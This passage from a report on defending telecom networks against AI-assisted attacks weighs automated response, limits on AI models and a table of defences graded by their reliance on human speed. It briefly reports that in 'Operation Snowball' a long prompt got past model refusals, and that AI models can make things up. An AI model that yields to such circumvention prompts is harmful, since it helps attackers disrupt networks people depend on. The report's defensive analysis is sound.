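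Automated response would also help, but it is less mature than automated attack. AT&T's security chief expects people to remain involved in some decisions because AI models can make things up. Automatic disconnection can also contribute to an outage, as it did when Optus's routers disconnected themselves, although no AI was involved. Operators could sensibly start by letting software suspend one account or isolate one server, with a firm cap on how much it can disconnect before a person approves more.

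### Can limits on AI models help?

AI developers can make attacks harder by training their models to refuse to help with them. They can also reserve the strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers, such as operators testing their own equipment, and close accounts that show signs of misuse.

Model refusals forced the BOSSAI operator to switch to weaker local models, but in Operation Snowball a long prompt was enough to avoid them. Account monitoring is difficult because an intruder looking for weaknesses in a router may send much the same requests as the engineer responsible for it. Vetting users helps tell the two apart, but a strict process could exclude small operators, which have the fewest security staff and may need AI help most.

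Developers can't enforce limits on copies of open-weight models that other people run. Limits on closed models therefore protect operators mainly until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken four to seven months. Badly maintained networks are protected for less time, and the limits may barely affect a state with its own models and specialists.

There is still a good case for the delay. An operator that installs fixes monthly can complete four to seven rounds of fixes in that time, and vetted defenders can use the better model to find flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Defenders get this head start again with each generation of models, for as long as the gap lasts. Making attacks less convenient also reduces their number. In the earlier example, 50 independent attempts with a 1.6% chance each gave attackers about a 56% chance of at least one success. If refusals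 and closed accounts cut the attempts to 25, that chance would fall to about a third.

But extra time helps only if operators use it. Telstra had known about its missing update since 2022, so a few more months would probably have made no difference.

### Which defences depend on fast people?

The table lists defences by how much they depend on human reaction speed, starting with the least dependent. The grades are judgements, and a defence with a high grade can still be useful. Engineers are essential for rebuilding a damaged network, but they can't be the only protection against an attack that takes minutes.

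| Defence | Dependence on human speed | Reason | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant logins | Low | The check is automatic, although staff replace lost keys | Large US operators report that stronger logins still stop many attacks |
| Isolated management plane | Low | It blocks access before anyone notices an attack | Rogers built one after 2022, with no known test in a major outage |
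| Automatic reversal of changes | Low | The router restores its own settings | Rogers had not set it up in 2022, and its value there is uncertain |
| Spare links and local exchanges | Low if capacity is ready | Routers can move traffic themselves | Pakistan stayed online in 2026 with reduced traffic |
| Switching emergency calls to another network | Low to medium | Phones switch themselves, but staff may have to turn off towers | 66 of 605 numbers switched in 2025, and rivals carried about 3,200 extra calls in 2026 |
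| Limits on AI models | Low to medium | Refusals are automatic, but people review some accounts | They hindered BOSSAI but not Operation Snowball |
| Approval by two people | Medium | Attackers can't rush a change through alone, but tired staff may approve it | Rogers skipped extra approval after its algorithm lowered the risk rating |
| Satellite backup | Medium | Staff have to choose which traffic gets priority | Tonga had limited service in 2022 |
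| Offline backups | Low for keeping data, high for restoring service | Intruders can't reach the copies, but people have to rebuild the systems | Kyivstar needed days to rebuild |
| Emergency roaming | High | Companies have to contact each other and agree to start | Canadian operators have used it for local damage |
| Installing urgent fixes | High | Staff have to assess, test and install each one | T-Mobile now mobilises for urgent flaws once or twice a month |
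| Emergency path to equipment | High | It helps only when engineers use it | Rogers lacked one and had to send staff to sites |
| Cable repair | High, but over weeks | Crews and ships set the pace, whatever the attacker's speed | Tonga waited more than five weeks |
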